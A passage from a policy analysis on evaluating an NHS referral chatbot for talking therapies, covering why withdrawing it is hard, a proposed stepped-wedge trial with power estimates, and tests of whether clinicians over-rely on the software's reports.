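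In the NHS, the obstacles to withdrawing a tool are more likely to be practical. A referral chatbot sends its answers into the service's electronic records, so removing it means rebuilding forms and booking systems. Contracts may also commit a service for a fixed period, although Limbic charges no fixed fee, which makes it easier to stop using than many products.

Staff will have reorganised their work as well. If a service handles 5,000 referrals a year through the chatbot and each assessment is 12.8 minutes shorter, withdrawing the software would add nearly 1,070 hours of assessment a year. Managers may already have used that time to treat more patients. New clinicians may also have less practice at taking a full history without a report in front of them.

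A tool can become too common to evaluate properly. About 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services were already using Limbic Access when NICE recommended it. If nearly all services adopt a chatbot, too few will be left without it for comparison, so researchers will have to compare current patients with past ones, even though funding, staffing and the patients will have changed.

NICE has so far withdrawn digital therapies only because they were no longer available. Germany's scheme is stronger in this respect because it sets a deadline and normally cuts a failed app's price to zero from the thirteenth month.

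### Keeping a comparison group during expansion

If the NHS introduced a tool to services in random order, it could compare services that had the tool with those still waiting for it. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. Few suppliers can install software everywhere at once, so randomising the order need not slow the rollout much.

For a referral chatbot, the NHS might recruit 60 services that don't yet use one. Researchers would randomly divide them into four groups of 15, balanced for service size and past recovery rates.

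| Months | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Usual referral | Usual referral | Usual referral | Usual referral |
| 7–12 | Chatbot | Usual referral | Usual referral | Usual referral |
| 13–18 | Chatbot | Chatbot | Usual referral | Usual referral |
| 19–24 | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot | Usual referral |
| 25–30 | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot |

Researchers would assign each patient to a period by referral date, then allow six more months for the last patients to finish treatment. The trial would take three years, the same as NICE's evidence period.

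The main outcome should be reliable recovery, with starting scores taken at the clinician's assessment in every period. Researchers should also count everyone who recovers in each area, in case the chatbot attracts people with milder problems. They would need to record waiting times, deterioration, crises and the experience of people who phone.

If each service completes 4,000 courses of treatment a year, the trial would include about 600,000 courses. Its precision depends more on how much each service's recovery rate varies over time than on the number of courses. If a service's rate in any half-year typically differs from its own average by two percentage points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.3 points. If the typical difference is three points, it would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 1.8 points. The trial could therefore confirm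 or rule out the 3.2-point gain that Limbic's researchers reported across 18 services.

The same trial could test whether clinicians over-rely on the software's report. For a random tenth of chatbot users, clinicians would write down their own view of the main problem before opening the report. Staff would still see any warning about suicide immediately. An independent interviewer could then assess some of these patients and some whose clinicians had read the report first. If clinicians who read the report first repeated more of its errors, this would show that human review was weaker than it seemed.

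Services that already use a chatbot could run a different test. Their websites could open the chat window automatically in some randomly chosen weeks and show an ordinary form first in others, with both routes available throughout. Suppose 60% of people use the chatbot in the first set of weeks and 30% in the second, and recovery is 0.3 percentage points higher in the first. If the order of the options affects recovery only through use of the chatbot, and doesn't change who applies, the estimated benefit for people who switched because of it is:

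0.3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.30) = 1 percentage point

Such a small difference would take data from many services to detect, but nobody would lose access to the chatbot or the form.
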